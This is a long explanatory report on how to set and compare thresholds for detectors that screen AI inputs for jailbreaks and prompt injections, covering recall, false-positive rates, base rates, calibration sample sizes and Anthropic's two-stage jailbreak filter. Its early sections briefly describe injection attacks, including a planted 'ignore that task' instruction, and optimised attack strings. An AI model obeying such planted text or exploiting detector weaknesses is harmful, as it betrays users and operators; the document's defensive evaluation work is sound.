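# Choosing operating points for malicious-input detectors and comparing them across datasets

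## Scores, thresholds and the two kinds of error

A malicious-input detector reads text on its way into an AI system and estimates whether it is an attack. These systems run on large language models, which receive both instructions and data as text and so can obey instructions from the wrong person. Developers train models to resist this, but attackers keep finding ways around the training. A detector adds a separate check, usually a smaller classifier trained to tell attacks from harmless text. As Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues point out in *PromptShield* (2025), an operator can put a detector in front of an existing model without retraining the model.

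A detector in front of a chatbot reads the user's prompt, and one in front of a summarising tool reads the document. For an agent, which is a model that acts by calling tools such as a mail client or a web browser, the detector reads whatever each tool returns. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the detector screens every tool output before it reaches the agent. When the detector flags an output, the software either drops it or stops the task and asks a human.

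The attacks come in three main forms:

- A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce harmful content which its training would otherwise make it refuse.
- A direct injection is text in the user's own prompt that tries to override the instructions of the application's developer.
- An indirect injection is an instruction that a third party plants in material the model reads on a user's behalf, such as an email, a web page or a calendar entry.

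Jailbreaks and injections overlap less than one might expect. In an example from Jacob and colleagues, a bot is asked to summarise a passage that contains an instruction to ignore that task and output the word "Injected." If the bot complies, the attack has succeeded even though the output is harmless. What counts as one input also depends on the form of the attack. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of how far detectors' scores can be trusted, uses a standalone prompt as the unit for jailbreaks and direct injections. For indirect injections, it uses an instruction inside a host document, because that is how the attack arrives in practice.

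For each input x, the detector returns a score s(x), and a higher score means the input is more likely malicious. The score is often an estimated probability between 0 and 1, but it doesn't have to be. The operator picks a threshold t, and the detector flags x whenever s(x) ≥ t. Only unflagged inputs go through. Lowering the threshold keeps every existing flag and can add new ones, on both attacks and harmless inputs, so an operator who lowers it to catch more attacks will generally get more false alarms too.

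### The measures

Researchers test a detector by running it on inputs whose true class they know and counting four outcomes. True positives (TP) are attacks that the detector flags, and false negatives (FN) are attacks that it lets through. False positives (FP) are benign inputs that it flags, and true negatives (TN) are benign inputs that it lets through.

The two errors hurt different people. A false negative lets an attack through to the model, where it may or may not succeed. A false positive blocks a legitimate user's request. Shire and Kim (2026) note in *PIDS-Bench* that this block is final because the input never reaches the model, whereas a user can sometimes get past a model's mistaken refusal by rephrasing.

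All the standard measures at a given threshold come from the counts of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. Evaluators have to choose which responses to include in these counts. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark for injection detection on web pages, leaves out failed, refused and malformed responses, except where it explicitly treats a refusal as a flag.

| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
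|---|---|---|
| Recall, or true-positive rate (TPR) | TP / (TP + FN) | share of attacks flagged |
| False-positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | share of benign inputs flagged |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | share of flagged inputs that are attacks |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / (TP + FN + FP + TN) | share of all inputs classified correctly |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | harmonic mean of precision and recall |

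The most important difference between the metrics in the table is their denominators. Recall is the fraction of attacks that the detector flags, and the FPR is the fraction of benign inputs that it flags. Precision, accuracy and F1 combine both classes, so their values also depend on the ratio of attacks to benign inputs in the test set.

Each threshold gives the detector a recall and an FPR, which together make up its operating point. Lowering the threshold from very high to very low moves the operating point from (0, 0), where the detector flags nothing, to (1, 1), where it flags everything. Plotting these points with FPR on the horizontal axis and recall on the vertical gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. A detector that flags at random stays on the diagonal.

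The area under this curve, the AUROC, condenses it into one number. It has a convenient reading as a probability. Draw one attack A and one benign input B at random; then

AUROC = P(s(A) > s(B)) + ½ P(s(A) = s(B)).

On a test set, the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is the fraction of all pairs of an attack and a benign input in which the attack scores higher, counting ties as half. It is about 0.5 for random scores and 1 for a perfect ranking.

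AUROC does not depend on a threshold, which is both its appeal and its weakness. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, warn that a detector can have a high AUROC and still miss most prompts from some family of attacks when the threshold is set to allow few false alarms. The strip of the ROC plot where the FPR is below 1% has an area of at most 0.01, so a detector that catches no attacks in that strip could still, in principle, reach an AUROC of 0.99.

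### One detector, two mixes of traffic

A hypothetical detector has a recall of 95% and an FPR of 2%. Its first test set contains 1,000 attacks and 1,000 benign inputs. Its second contains 100,000 inputs, of which 100 are attacks.

| | 1,000 attacks, 1,000 benign | 100 attacks, 99,900 benign |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 950 | 95 |
| False negatives | 50 | 5 |
| False positives | 20 | 1,998 |
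| True negatives | 980 | 97,902 |
| Recall | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| FPR | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Precision | 0.98 | 0.045 |
| F1 | 0.96 | 0.087 |
| Accuracy | 0.965 | 0.980 |

The detector's F1 falls from 0.96 on the balanced set to 0.087 on the second set, where it raises 21 false alarms for every attack it catches. Its accuracy still rises, because almost all inputs in the second set are benign and the detector classifies about 98% of those correctly. A detector that never flagged anything would have an even higher accuracy of 0.999, but it would catch no attacks.

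The detector itself is the same in both columns. Only the base rate, the share of attacks among all inputs, has moved, from one half to one in a thousand. Writing π for the base rate makes the dependence explicit:

- precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR)
- accuracy = π·TPR + (1 − π)·(1 − FPR)
- F1 = 2π·TPR / (π·(1 + TPR) + (1 − π)·FPR)

The odd result for accuracy follows from the first two lines. A detector is more accurate than one that never fires exactly when π·TPR exceeds (1 − π)·FPR, that is, when its precision exceeds one half. At one attack in a thousand and a recall of 95%, this requires an FPR below about 0.095%.

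Unlike accuracy, F1 gives the silent detector no credit, but its ranking of two detectors can still reverse when the share of attacks changes. A second detector that catches 70% of attacks and flags 0.1% of benign inputs has an F1 of 0.82 on the balanced set, against 0.96 for the first detector. When one input in a thousand is an attack, the second detector's F1 is 0.52, against 0.087 for the first. Two teams could therefore test the same two detectors correctly and recommend different ones because one team collected more benign text. Accuracy and F1 depend on the test set's class mix as well as on the detector, so they are hard to interpret unless that mix resembles the traffic the detector will meet.

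### Axelsson's base-rate argument

This problem arose in computer security long before language models, in intrusion detection systems, which search a computer's activity logs for signs of a break-in. Axelsson gave the argument its standard form in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000).

Suppose a medical test is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. A patient who tests positive then has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because healthy people far outnumber sick people. People who judge such cases by intuition tend to ignore how rare the disease is, which is called the base-rate fallacy.

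Axelsson then imagines a small computer installation with a couple of dozen users. It produces about 1,000,000 log records a day and has perhaps two attempted intrusions, each affecting about ten records, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000. He uses Bayes' theorem to calculate the probability that an alarm is genuine, which he calls the Bayesian detection rate and which is the same as precision. With perfect recall and an FPR of 1 in 100,000, about 66% of alarms are genuine. Cutting recall to 0.7 lowers that only to about 58%, but raising the FPR to 1 in 1,000 lowers it to around 2% even with perfect recall.

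The asymmetry follows from the ratio of true to false alarms, which equals π/(1 − π) times TPR/FPR. Raising the TPR from 0.7 to its maximum of 1 improves this ratio by a factor of about 1.4, whereas changes in the FPR can improve or worsen it by factors of a hundred. Axelsson concluded that intrusion detection systems are limited by their ability to suppress false alarms, not their ability to recognise intrusions. Several systems whose published results he reviewed had false-positive rates between ten and a thousand times too high for his scenario.

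In Axelsson's argument, the alarms go to a security officer with other duties, and he thought most operators would stop paying attention if even half the alarms were false. He based this on studies of industrial plant control, since nobody had run the experiment for intrusion detection. He acknowledged that his base rate was also an assumption.

In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) list inappropriate performance measures among ten common pitfalls. They use artificial data with about one positive in a hundred to show that a classifier's ROC curve can look excellent even when its precision is too low for many uses. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) finds that the field still lacks a clear idea of what counts as a low false alarm rate.

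### The same arithmetic for AI inputs

Jacob and colleagues apply the argument to injection detectors and call it the base rate problem. Their hardest case is a company that screens all traffic to its model. Much of that traffic is ordinary conversation, in which users have little reason to inject instructions against themselves, so nearly every flag there would be a false positive. They conclude that a deployable detector needs an extremely low FPR.

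Shire and Kim quantify the effect for a detector they trained, whose F1 on held-out test data is above 0.98. Its precision is 0.893 with nine benign inputs to each attack, and 0.070 with 999.

Evaluations have been slow to reflect this, at least for the related detectors that look for hijacked agents in records of their tool calls. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, checked eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, and that none of the evaluations varied this share. In their own experiments, a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 had a precision of 0.076 when 2% of sessions were attacks, or about twelve false alerts for each true one.

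Nobody knows the right base rate to use, and it differs between deployments. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for predictive monitoring of language models, reports precision at a base rate of 8%, a rough figure for the share of malicious queries in real use. For the detector in the worked example, a base rate of 8% gives a precision of 0.81, 2% gives 0.49, and 0.1% gives 0.045. Readers can calculate precision for their own estimate of the base rate if a paper reports recall and FPR, but not if it reports only F1 on a balanced set.

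Axelsson cared about precision because false alarms wasted an officer's time. When a detector blocks inputs automatically, false alarms instead block harmless users, and the FPR measures how often this happens. At an FPR of 2%, one legitimate request in fifty fails, however many attackers there are. The effect is larger for agents, because Liu counts a task as blocked if the detector flags any of its tool outputs. If a task involves ten harmless outputs and the errors are independent, an FPR of 2% per output blocks 18% of such tasks.

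Recall and FPR are therefore the numbers to compare, but both change with the threshold, and a detector can look good on either one alone. Researchers therefore fix one and compare detectors on the other. Some fix recall at a high value, such as 95%, and measure what fraction of benign inputs the detector flags. Others fix FPR at a low value, such as 1% or 0.1%, and measure what fraction of attacks it catches. They set the threshold using the attack scores when fixing recall and the benign scores when fixing FPR.

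This removes the ratio of attacks to benign inputs from the comparison, but the results still depend on which inputs each class contains. The detector with the AUROC of 0.879 flagged 11.8% of ordinary benign sessions and 38.7% of the benchmark's hard negatives (non-attacks that are difficult to tell from attacks). At the same threshold and a fixed 2% base rate, Abbasi and colleagues got a precision of 0.117 when all the negatives were ordinary benign sessions and 0.039 when all were hard negatives.

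## Computing the false-positive rate at a fixed recall

To compute a detector's FPR at a fixed recall, an evaluator needs two lists of numbers: the scores of n attacks and the scores of m benign inputs. For a target recall r, the steps are:

1. Sort the attack scores from high to low, so that a(1) ≥ a(2) ≥ … ≥ a(n).
2. Multiply r by n and round up to get k.
3. Take the k-th score, a(k), as the threshold.
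4. Count the benign scores at or above a(k) and divide by m.

The threshold a(k) gives the lowest FPR the detector can reach at the target recall, because a higher threshold would catch fewer than k attacks and a lower one could not reduce false alarms.

Recall at a fixed FPR works the other way round. A recall target is a minimum, whereas an FPR target α is a maximum, so here the evaluator rounds down:

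1. Sort the benign scores from high to low, so that b(1) ≥ b(2) ≥ … ≥ b(m).
2. Multiply α by m and round down to get c, the number of false alarms allowed.
3. Set the threshold just above b(c+1), so that the detector flags only inputs with a higher score than that.
4. Count the attack scores above b(c+1) and divide by n.

A threshold exactly at b(c+1) would flag at least c + 1 benign inputs, which is over the allowance.

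### Ten attacks and twenty benign inputs

Suppose a detector gives these scores:

- Attacks: 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.92, 0.88, 0.81, 0.74, 0.62, 0.41, 0.18
- Benign inputs: 0.90, 0.66, 0.55, 0.43, 0.30, 0.22, 0.19, 0.15, 0.12, 0.10, 0.08, 0.07, 0.06, 0.05, 0.04, 0.03, 0.03, 0.02, 0.02, 0.01

The attack outscores the benign input in 184 of the 200 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.92. For 90% recall, k is 9, so the threshold is the ninth-highest attack score, 0.41. Four benign inputs score at least that much (0.90, 0.66, 0.55 and 0.43), which makes the FPR 4/20, or 20%.

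| Target recall | k | Threshold | Benign inputs flagged | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8 | 0.62 | 2 of 20 | 10% |
| 90% | 9 | 0.41 | 4 of 20 | 20% |
| 95% | 10 | 0.18 | 7 of 20 | 35% |
| 100% | 10 | 0.18 | 7 of 20 | 35% |

The last two rows are the same because 95% of ten attacks is 9.5, so the detector must catch all ten to reach either target. The two targets can give different thresholds only if the test set has at least 20 attacks. With fewer, both thresholds depend only on the lowest-scoring attack. Removing the attack at 0.18 would lower the FPR at 95% recall from 35% to 20%.

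At a 5% FPR, the detector may flag one of the twenty benign inputs, so the threshold can be just above the second-highest benign score, 0.66. Seven attacks score above that, so recall is 70%. A 1% FPR would allow 0.2 false alarms, which rounds down to zero. The threshold must then be above the highest benign score, 0.90, and recall drops to 40%. A 1% target allows no false alarms whenever there are fewer than 100 benign inputs.

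### Ties and interpolation

The procedures above still give correct answers when scores tie, but the operator has fewer operating points to choose from, because no threshold can separate two inputs with the same score. Suppose the detector kept only the first decimal of each score, so that 0.97 became 0.9 and 0.18 became 0.1. The FPR at 100% recall would rise from 35% to 50%, because three more benign inputs would tie with the lowest-scoring attack. Recall at 1% FPR would fall from 40% to zero, because the highest-scoring benign input would tie with the four highest-scoring attacks.

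Scores can be this coarse when the detector is a general-purpose language model. In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) had two such models estimate how likely an email was to be malicious. Claude Sonnet 4 produced only 11 different values and GPT-4o only 10, while a small classifier trained for the task produced 1,176. For a target FPR of 1%, the practical choices with GPT-4o were 0.1% FPR at 56.4% recall or 1.5% FPR at 88.7% recall.

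An evaluator can fill such gaps by interpolating, which means drawing a straight line between two operating points. In the example, the midpoint between the points for thresholds 0.41 and 0.18 has a recall of 95% and an FPR of 27.5%. No single threshold produces that pair, so the detector could reach it only by applying one of the two thresholds at random, with equal probability, to each input.

Bista and colleagues tried this kind of random tie-breaking on GPT-4o's scores. It raised recall to 80% at an average FPR of 1.1%, but 17.2% of the decisions then depended on the random draw. This is a weakness in a security filter because an attacker who can resubmit an input gets another draw. Getting finer scores by averaging three randomised GPT-4o runs instead of using one worked better. It raised the number of distinct scores from 33 to 105, and recall rose from 28.5% to 73.2% with the FPR steady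 at about 0.5%.

### Ten times as much benign text

If every benign score in the example appeared ten times, the test set would have 200 benign inputs instead of 20, with the same distribution of scores and the same detector.

| Threshold | Recall | FPR | F1 with 20 benign inputs | F1 with 200 benign inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 40% | 0% | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 0.74 | 70% | 5% | 0.78 | 0.52 |
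| 0.62 | 80% | 10% | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| 0.41 | 90% | 20% | 0.78 | 0.31 |
| 0.18 | 100% | 35% | 0.74 | 0.22 |

An operator who picks the threshold with the highest F1 would choose 0.62 on the smaller set and 0.92 on the larger one. Recall would drop from 80% to 40% only because the larger set has more harmless text. The false-positive rate at 90% recall is 20% on both sets, since the detector flags 4 of 20 harmless inputs in the smaller set and 40 of 200 in the larger one.

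Minimising the total number of errors has the same weakness. *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018), a paper on text classification, illustrates this with two bell-shaped score distributions. The type I error is the one the user most wants to limit, and a threshold of 1.65 holds it at 5% whatever the class mix. When the other class becomes twice as common, the threshold that minimises total error moves down to 0.65, where the type I error is 25.7%.

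### How much a small test set can prove

The FPR of 20% in the example comes from four false alarms on twenty benign inputs, and another sample of twenty could easily give a different figure. If a detector raises no false alarms on n independent benign inputs, this shows with 95% confidence only that its FPR is below about 3/n. A detector with a true FPR of p has a (1 − p)^n chance of raising no false alarms, and this chance drops to 5% when p is about 3/n.

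In the example, no benign input reaches the threshold of 0.92, so the measured FPR is zero, but the true rate could be as high as 14%. Supporting a claim that the rate is below 1% requires about 300 benign inputs without a false alarm, and supporting a claim that it is below 0.1% requires about 3,000.

*SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) reports such bounds for a detector of attacks in text and images. One configuration raised no false alarms on 460 benign images, giving an upper bound of 0.80% on the false-positive rate. Another missed none of 646 attacks that used images, giving an upper bound of 0.57% on the miss rate. Both bounds are a little above 3/n because they match two-sided 95% intervals, which leave a 2.5% chance of error on each side and give a bound of about 3.7/n.

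A recall target similarly requires a minimum number of calibration attacks. Suppose an operator wants to be 95% confident of catching at least 95% of attacks. The most cautious threshold the calibration attacks can supply is their lowest score. This threshold catches less than 95% of attacks only if none of the n calibration attacks came from the lowest-scoring 5% of the attack population, which has probability 0.95^n. That probability is 5.1% with 58 attacks and 4.8% with 59, so the operator needs at least 59.

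With exactly 59 attacks, one mislabelled input with a very low score could lower the threshold and raise the FPR. An operator with 93 attacks can leave the lowest-scoring one below the threshold and keep the same guarantee. The ten attacks in the example are far too few. Even with the threshold at 0.18, the operator could be only 40% confident that true recall is at least 95%.

### The Neyman-Pearson rule

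These minimum sample sizes are special cases of a rule from Neyman-Pearson classification, an approach from hypothesis testing that caps one error rate and minimizes the other. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)*, turned this approach into a procedure that works with any classifier that produces scores. They call the capped error the type I error and note that users can switch the class labels. The cap can therefore apply to either the FPR or the share of attacks missed, which covers both conventions for testing detectors.

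They first showed in a simulation that the obvious method fails. They drew 1,000 datasets of 1,000 points each and, for each one, picked the lowest threshold that kept the measured type I error at or below 5%. Only about half of these thresholds kept the true error below 5%. Cross-validation, which averages the measured error over several splits of the data, did no better. Both methods set the measured error right at the target, so the true error exceeds the target about half the time.

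Their rule aims lower by a calculated margin. The user chooses a cap α and a tolerance δ, the acceptable chance that the true error exceeds the cap. The user also sets aside n examples of the capped class that played no part in training. If the cap is on the FPR, these are benign inputs. Sort their scores from low to high, and let the detector flag anything above the k-th. The chance that the true FPR exceeds α is then at most

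v(k) = Σ (from j = k to n) C(n, j) (1 − α)^j α^(n−j).

C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n. The sum is the probability that at most n − k of the n scores fall in the top α of the benign distribution. The rule takes the smallest k for which v(k) ≤ δ.

Even the highest score, k = n, is good enough only if (1 − α)^n ≤ δ, so n must be at least log δ / log(1 − α), which is 59 when α and δ are both 5%. (The paper's other two examples are swapped. The formula gives 29 for a cap of 10% with a tolerance of 5%, and 45 for a cap of 5% with a tolerance of 10%.) With a tolerance of 5%, a cap of 1% needs 299 benign inputs and a cap of 0.1% needs 2,995. *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) restates the rule with defaults of 10% for both α and δ, for which 22 examples are enough.

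Bista and colleagues used a different rule, conformal calibration, which gives a weaker guarantee. It compares each new input with n benign calibration inputs, counts how many of those score at least as high, adds one and divides by n + 1. The detector flags the input if the result is no more than α. This keeps the FPR at or below α on average over many calibration sets, but any one set can give a threshold so low that the FPR exceeds α.

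The table gives the result of each rule for a 1% cap and 1,000 benign calibration inputs, assuming no ties.

| Rule | Calibration inputs above the cut-off | Average FPR on new inputs | Chance that the true FPR exceeds 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured FPR of at most 1% | 10 | 1.10% | 58% |
| Conformal calibration | 9 | 1.00% | 46% |
| Neyman-Pearson, δ = 5% | 4 | 0.50% | 3% |

Authors don't always specify whether a bound on the false-positive rate applies to the average over possible calibration sets or, with some stated confidence, to the one set they used. *Towards Computational Provenance* (2026), a study of signals hidden in generated text, sets its threshold at the highest of 512 calibration scores. It correctly puts the chance that a new signal-free example exceeds this threshold at no more than 1 in 513, or about 0.2%, averaged over possible calibration sets. The 95% confidence bound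 for one particular set of 512 is about 0.6%. An operator who recalibrates often can reasonably use the average, but the confidence bound is the better choice for one who keeps the same threshold for a year.

The stricter rule lowers recall. It also assumes that the calibration inputs are independent draws from the population of inputs the detector will receive. Copying 20 benign scores ten times produces 200 scores but adds no information to the original 20. Similarly, 59 rewordings of one jailbreak do not count as 59 independent attacks.

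### Bootstrap intervals

The bounds so far apply to errors counted at a given threshold. In FPR at fixed recall, the threshold itself depends on which attacks happen to be in the test set, so the result has two sources of error. Evaluators usually estimate their combined effect with a stratified bootstrap:

1. Draw n scores at random from the n attack scores, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
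2. Do the same with the m benign scores.
3. Find the threshold again on the new attack scores, and compute the FPR on the new benign scores.
4. Repeat this a thousand times or more, and report the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

"Stratified" means that the evaluator resamples each class separately. Otherwise the number of attacks would vary between draws, and a draw from a small test set could contain hardly any.

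For the ten attacks and twenty benign inputs, the 95% interval for the FPR at 90% recall runs from 0% to 50%. This interval shows how well the test measures the detector's FPR at that recall. If the evaluator instead keeps the threshold at 0.41 in every draw, the interval runs from 5% to 40% and describes the FPR of a detector already running at that threshold.

When two methods are tested on the same inputs, the evaluator should use the same resamples for both and compute an interval for the difference. Bista and colleagues did this for two ways of setting a threshold on the same classifier, with malicious emails making up 2% of the traffic. One produced 83 false alarms per 10,000 emails, with an interval of 55 to 113, and the other produced 58, with an interval of 35 to 83. The difference of 25 has an interval of 10 to 43, which excludes zero even though the two separate intervals overlap.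 This is because both thresholds are applied to the same emails, so much of the sampling error cancels out.

The bootstrap fails when no benign input in the test set raises a false alarm. Every resample then has no false alarms either, so the interval is 0% to 0%. The 3/n bound is appropriate in this case.

### PVDetector's hundred benign queries

In *PVDetector*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) describe an injection detector for agents with a narrow job, such as answering questions about recipes. The detector uses the language model's internal activations to score how strongly a query conflicts with the agent's rules. The researchers set its threshold so that the FPR was at most 1% on 100 randomly chosen benign queries, then tested it on the remaining queries.

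They calibrated two rival detectors in the same way. One is a perplexity filter, which flags text that a language model rates as improbable. The other, JailGuard, compares a model's responses to altered versions of the same input. For each agent, the benign queries came from a single generation procedure and the calibration sample was random, so chance alone should separate calibration from test. These are the FPRs they measured on the test queries:

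| Agent and underlying model | PVDetector | Perplexity filter | JailGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.85% | 2.88% | 0.85% |
| Recipes, Qwen2.5 7B | 2.68% | 2.46% | 3.12% |
| Recipes, Qwen2.5 14B | 0.34% | 0.34% | 3.41% |
| Travel, Llama 3.1 8B | 2.04% | 0.82% | 1.84% |
| Travel, Qwen2.5 7B | 1.32% | 1.59% | 1.59% |

Ten of the fifteen figures are above the 1% target, and the average is 1.7%. PVDetector's FPR was 1.34% and 3.67% on two other agents, although Wang and colleagues do not explicitly say they set those thresholds the same way.

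The theory predicts misses of about this size. With 100 benign queries, a 1% cap allows one false alarm, so the threshold can be anywhere between the highest and second-highest benign scores. If it is close to the highest, the FPR on new queries averages 1%, with a 37% chance of exceeding 1% and a 95% chance of staying below 3.0%. If it is close to the second-highest, the FPR averages 2%, with a 74% chance of exceeding 1% and a 95% chance of staying below 4.7%. The measured figures fit this range, but the fifteen results aren't independent, because the detectors in each row share the same queries.

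Wang and colleagues claim that PVDetector has the lowest FPR among the methods that need a threshold, but the perplexity filter does slightly better with the recipe agent on Qwen2.5 7B. More importantly, they set all three detectors in the table to the same target FPR of 1%, and differences of this size can come from the calibration sample alone. It would be better to compare the detectors' recall at the same realised FPR. PVDetector's recall was close to perfect, but some of those results also rest on small samples. It missed none of the recipe-agent attacks made with GCG, a method that optimises a string of text to defeat the model, but each of those tests had only 100 attacks. With no misses in 100 attacks, a single test puts an upper bound of about 3% on the miss rate.

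They would have needed 299 benign calibration queries to be 95% confident of an FPR below 1%. A language model wrote the queries, so generating more would have been easy. Tehabsim and colleagues calibrated on 200 benign prompts in one of their settings. That is enough to be 95% confident of an FPR below 5%, provided at most four of the 200 score above the threshold, but too few for 1%.

Bista and colleagues measured how random variation in the FPR shrinks as the calibration set grows. They set their trained classifier's threshold to target a 1% FPR, using random subsets drawn from 2,000 legitimate emails. The average FPR was 0.6% at every subset size, but the standard deviation fell from 0.6 percentage points with 100 emails to 0.3 with 500 and 0.2 with 1,000. They recommend calibrating on at least 1,000 legitimate emails.

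### Thresholds chosen on the test set

The procedures at the start of this section choose the threshold on the same data used to report the result. This is acceptable for ranking detectors, because every detector gets the same treatment. However, the result is too favourable as a forecast of performance in use, because the threshold was chosen to make one of the two error rates meet its target on that data.

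In the example, the threshold of 0.41 catches exactly nine of the ten attacks because the evaluator chose it to do so. A new attack from the same population has a 9/11 chance of scoring at least as high as the ninth-highest of ten earlier attacks, so the expected recall is 82% rather than 90%. The FPR of 20% doesn't have this bias, since the benign scores weren't used to choose the threshold. When the evaluator fixes the FPR, the measured FPR is biased instead. A threshold just above 0.66 flags 5% of the benign test inputs, but it would flag 2/21 of new ones on average, or 9.5%.

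This bias shrinks as the test set grows. With 10,000 benign inputs and a 1% target, the expected FPR on new inputs is 1.01%. Picking the threshold with the highest F1 on the test set also overstates performance, because the maximum will partly reflect chance features of that sample.

An operator has to choose the threshold before seeing the inputs the detector will face, which is a more serious problem that a large test set does not remove. Bista and colleagues call a threshold chosen with the test labels an oracle. They point out that it could match the conformal threshold exactly, but nobody could have known to choose it in advance. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) chooses its threshold without any data from the held-out source. It fixes its limits on alarm rates and a grid of candidate thresholds beforehand, then takes the lowest threshold that stays within those limits on validation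 data from known sources.

The results for SALLIE show how much an oracle threshold can understate the FPR. Azov and colleagues set each threshold so that the FPR was at most 0.1% on validation data, then kept it fixed for the test. The validation data included more than 14,000 benign texts, so sampling error in the threshold should have been small. On the test set, the version built on Gemma-3 flagged 6% of benign texts, and the version built on Phi-3.5 flagged 11% of benign images. The benign test inputs came from different datasets than the validation inputs. Oracle thresholds, chosen on the test set, would have kept the reported FPR at 0.1% or less in both cases.

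## Holding recall high: the first stage of Anthropic's jailbreak filter

The choice between fixing recall and fixing the false-positive rate depends mostly on what happens after each kind of error. Fixing recall suits a detector whose misses nobody can undo and whose false alarms do little harm.

Some missed detections do permanent damage. *CLASP* (Le Mercier, Demeester and Develder, 2026) studies attacks on state space models, which are language models that keep a running memory of what they have read. A short malicious string can wipe much of this memory, and the model cannot recover it, so a detector is useful only if it flags the string before the model reads it. A missed jailbreak can also be irreversible, since a model that has given someone dangerous instructions cannot take them back.

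A false alarm does little harm if a flag leads to a second check instead of a refusal. Le Mercier and colleagues tested their detector on résumés and recommend that a person review the flagged ones, because automatic rejection could unfairly exclude legitimate candidates. The second check can also be a slower, more accurate classifier.

Defenders can also see from a stated recall how much protection the detector provides. Others can test a security claim such as "This filter catches 99% of the attacks in our collection." A defender who knows only that the filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless traffic can't tell how many attacks it catches.

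*Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) uses recall as its main measure for identifying jailbreak techniques because low recall could let malicious requests through. Azov and colleagues instead capped the FPR because they consider false alarms damaging in a filter that runs on live traffic.

### Where FPR at 95% recall comes from

The metric is older than language-model security. *Learning Local Image Descriptors with Deep Siamese and Triplet Convolutional Networks* (2015) used it to evaluate systems that decide whether two small image patches show the same point in a scene. The threshold is set so that the system accepts 95% of matching pairs, and the metric is the share of non-matching pairs that the system also accepts. *Learning Spread-out Local Feature Descriptors* (2017) called this the standard metric of earlier work.

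The metric then spread to out-of-distribution detection, which aims to spot inputs unlike a model's training data. There it took on two opposite meanings. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) treats familiar images as the positive class, so its "FPR at 95% TPR" is the share of unfamiliar images the system accepts when it accepts 95% of familiar ones. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) treats unfamiliar inputs as positive, so the metric is the share of familiar inputs that raise a false alarm when the detector catches 95% of unfamiliar ones.

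For a malicious-input detector, attacks take the place of the unfamiliar inputs. Hendrycks and colleagues' definition then gives FPR at 95% recall, the same metric used in earlier sections. Liang and colleagues' definition gives the share of attacks missed at a 5% FPR, so it follows the convention of fixing the false-alarm rate. The detector in the earlier example, tested on ten attacks and twenty benign inputs, scores 35% on the first definition and 30% on the second.

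Both definitions are still in use. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) treats familiar inputs as the positive class, while *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) treats anomalies as positive. Anyone comparing published figures first has to check which class is positive.

Hendrycks and colleagues wanted one strict threshold because it separates strong detectors clearly. For example, in one test, Liang and colleagues' method raised the AUROC only from 95.3% to 99.1%, but it cut the share of unfamiliar images accepted from 34.7% to 4.3%.

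The 95% figure is only a convention. *In or Out?* (2023) calls it the most common choice in out-of-distribution detection, and Hendrycks and colleagues used 95% for images and 90% for text. A security filter with 95% recall misses one attack in twenty, which may be far too many.

### A cheap probe in front of a stronger classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a filter that Anthropic built to stop jailbreaks from extracting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its classifiers are trained on synthetic examples based on a "constitution", a set of written rules about what is allowed. The filter checks the prompt, then keeps scoring the exchange while the model writes its answer, so it covers more than an input-only detector.

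The researchers' first two-stage version used two language models. The smaller one, at about a third of the larger one's cost, read everything and passed on whatever it flagged. They set its threshold so that it flagged "the vast majority" of examples from internal red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to break the system. This is a recall target, although the paper gives no number for it. They set the larger model's threshold to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. The system therefore used both conventions, holding recall high in the first stage, where a flag led to a second look, and false alarms low in the second, where a flag led to a refusal.

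About 10% of traffic reached the larger model. The cascade's first stage uses about 33% of the compute needed to run the larger model on all traffic, and the second stage uses about 10%. The first stage therefore accounts for 77% of the cascade's compute, which matches the share Cunningham and colleagues report.

The production version replaces the smaller model with a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of Claude's internal activations. Claude computes these activations anyway while answering, so the probe adds almost no compute. Its score is a running average over recent tokens, which keeps a single odd word from triggering it. When the score exceeds a threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score weights the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45.

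Cunningham and colleagues ran this version on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 in a shadow deployment, where the filter scored live traffic without acting on it. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the whole filter flagged 0.05% for refusal. Anthropic's post about the work, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate on harmless queries. The paper's figure covers all queries, but if attacks are rare, the rate on harmless queries cannot be noticeably higher.

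Both documents compare the 0.05% with the first published system's 0.38%, which Anthropic presents as an 87% drop. The paper's comparison of four systems supports a smaller claim.

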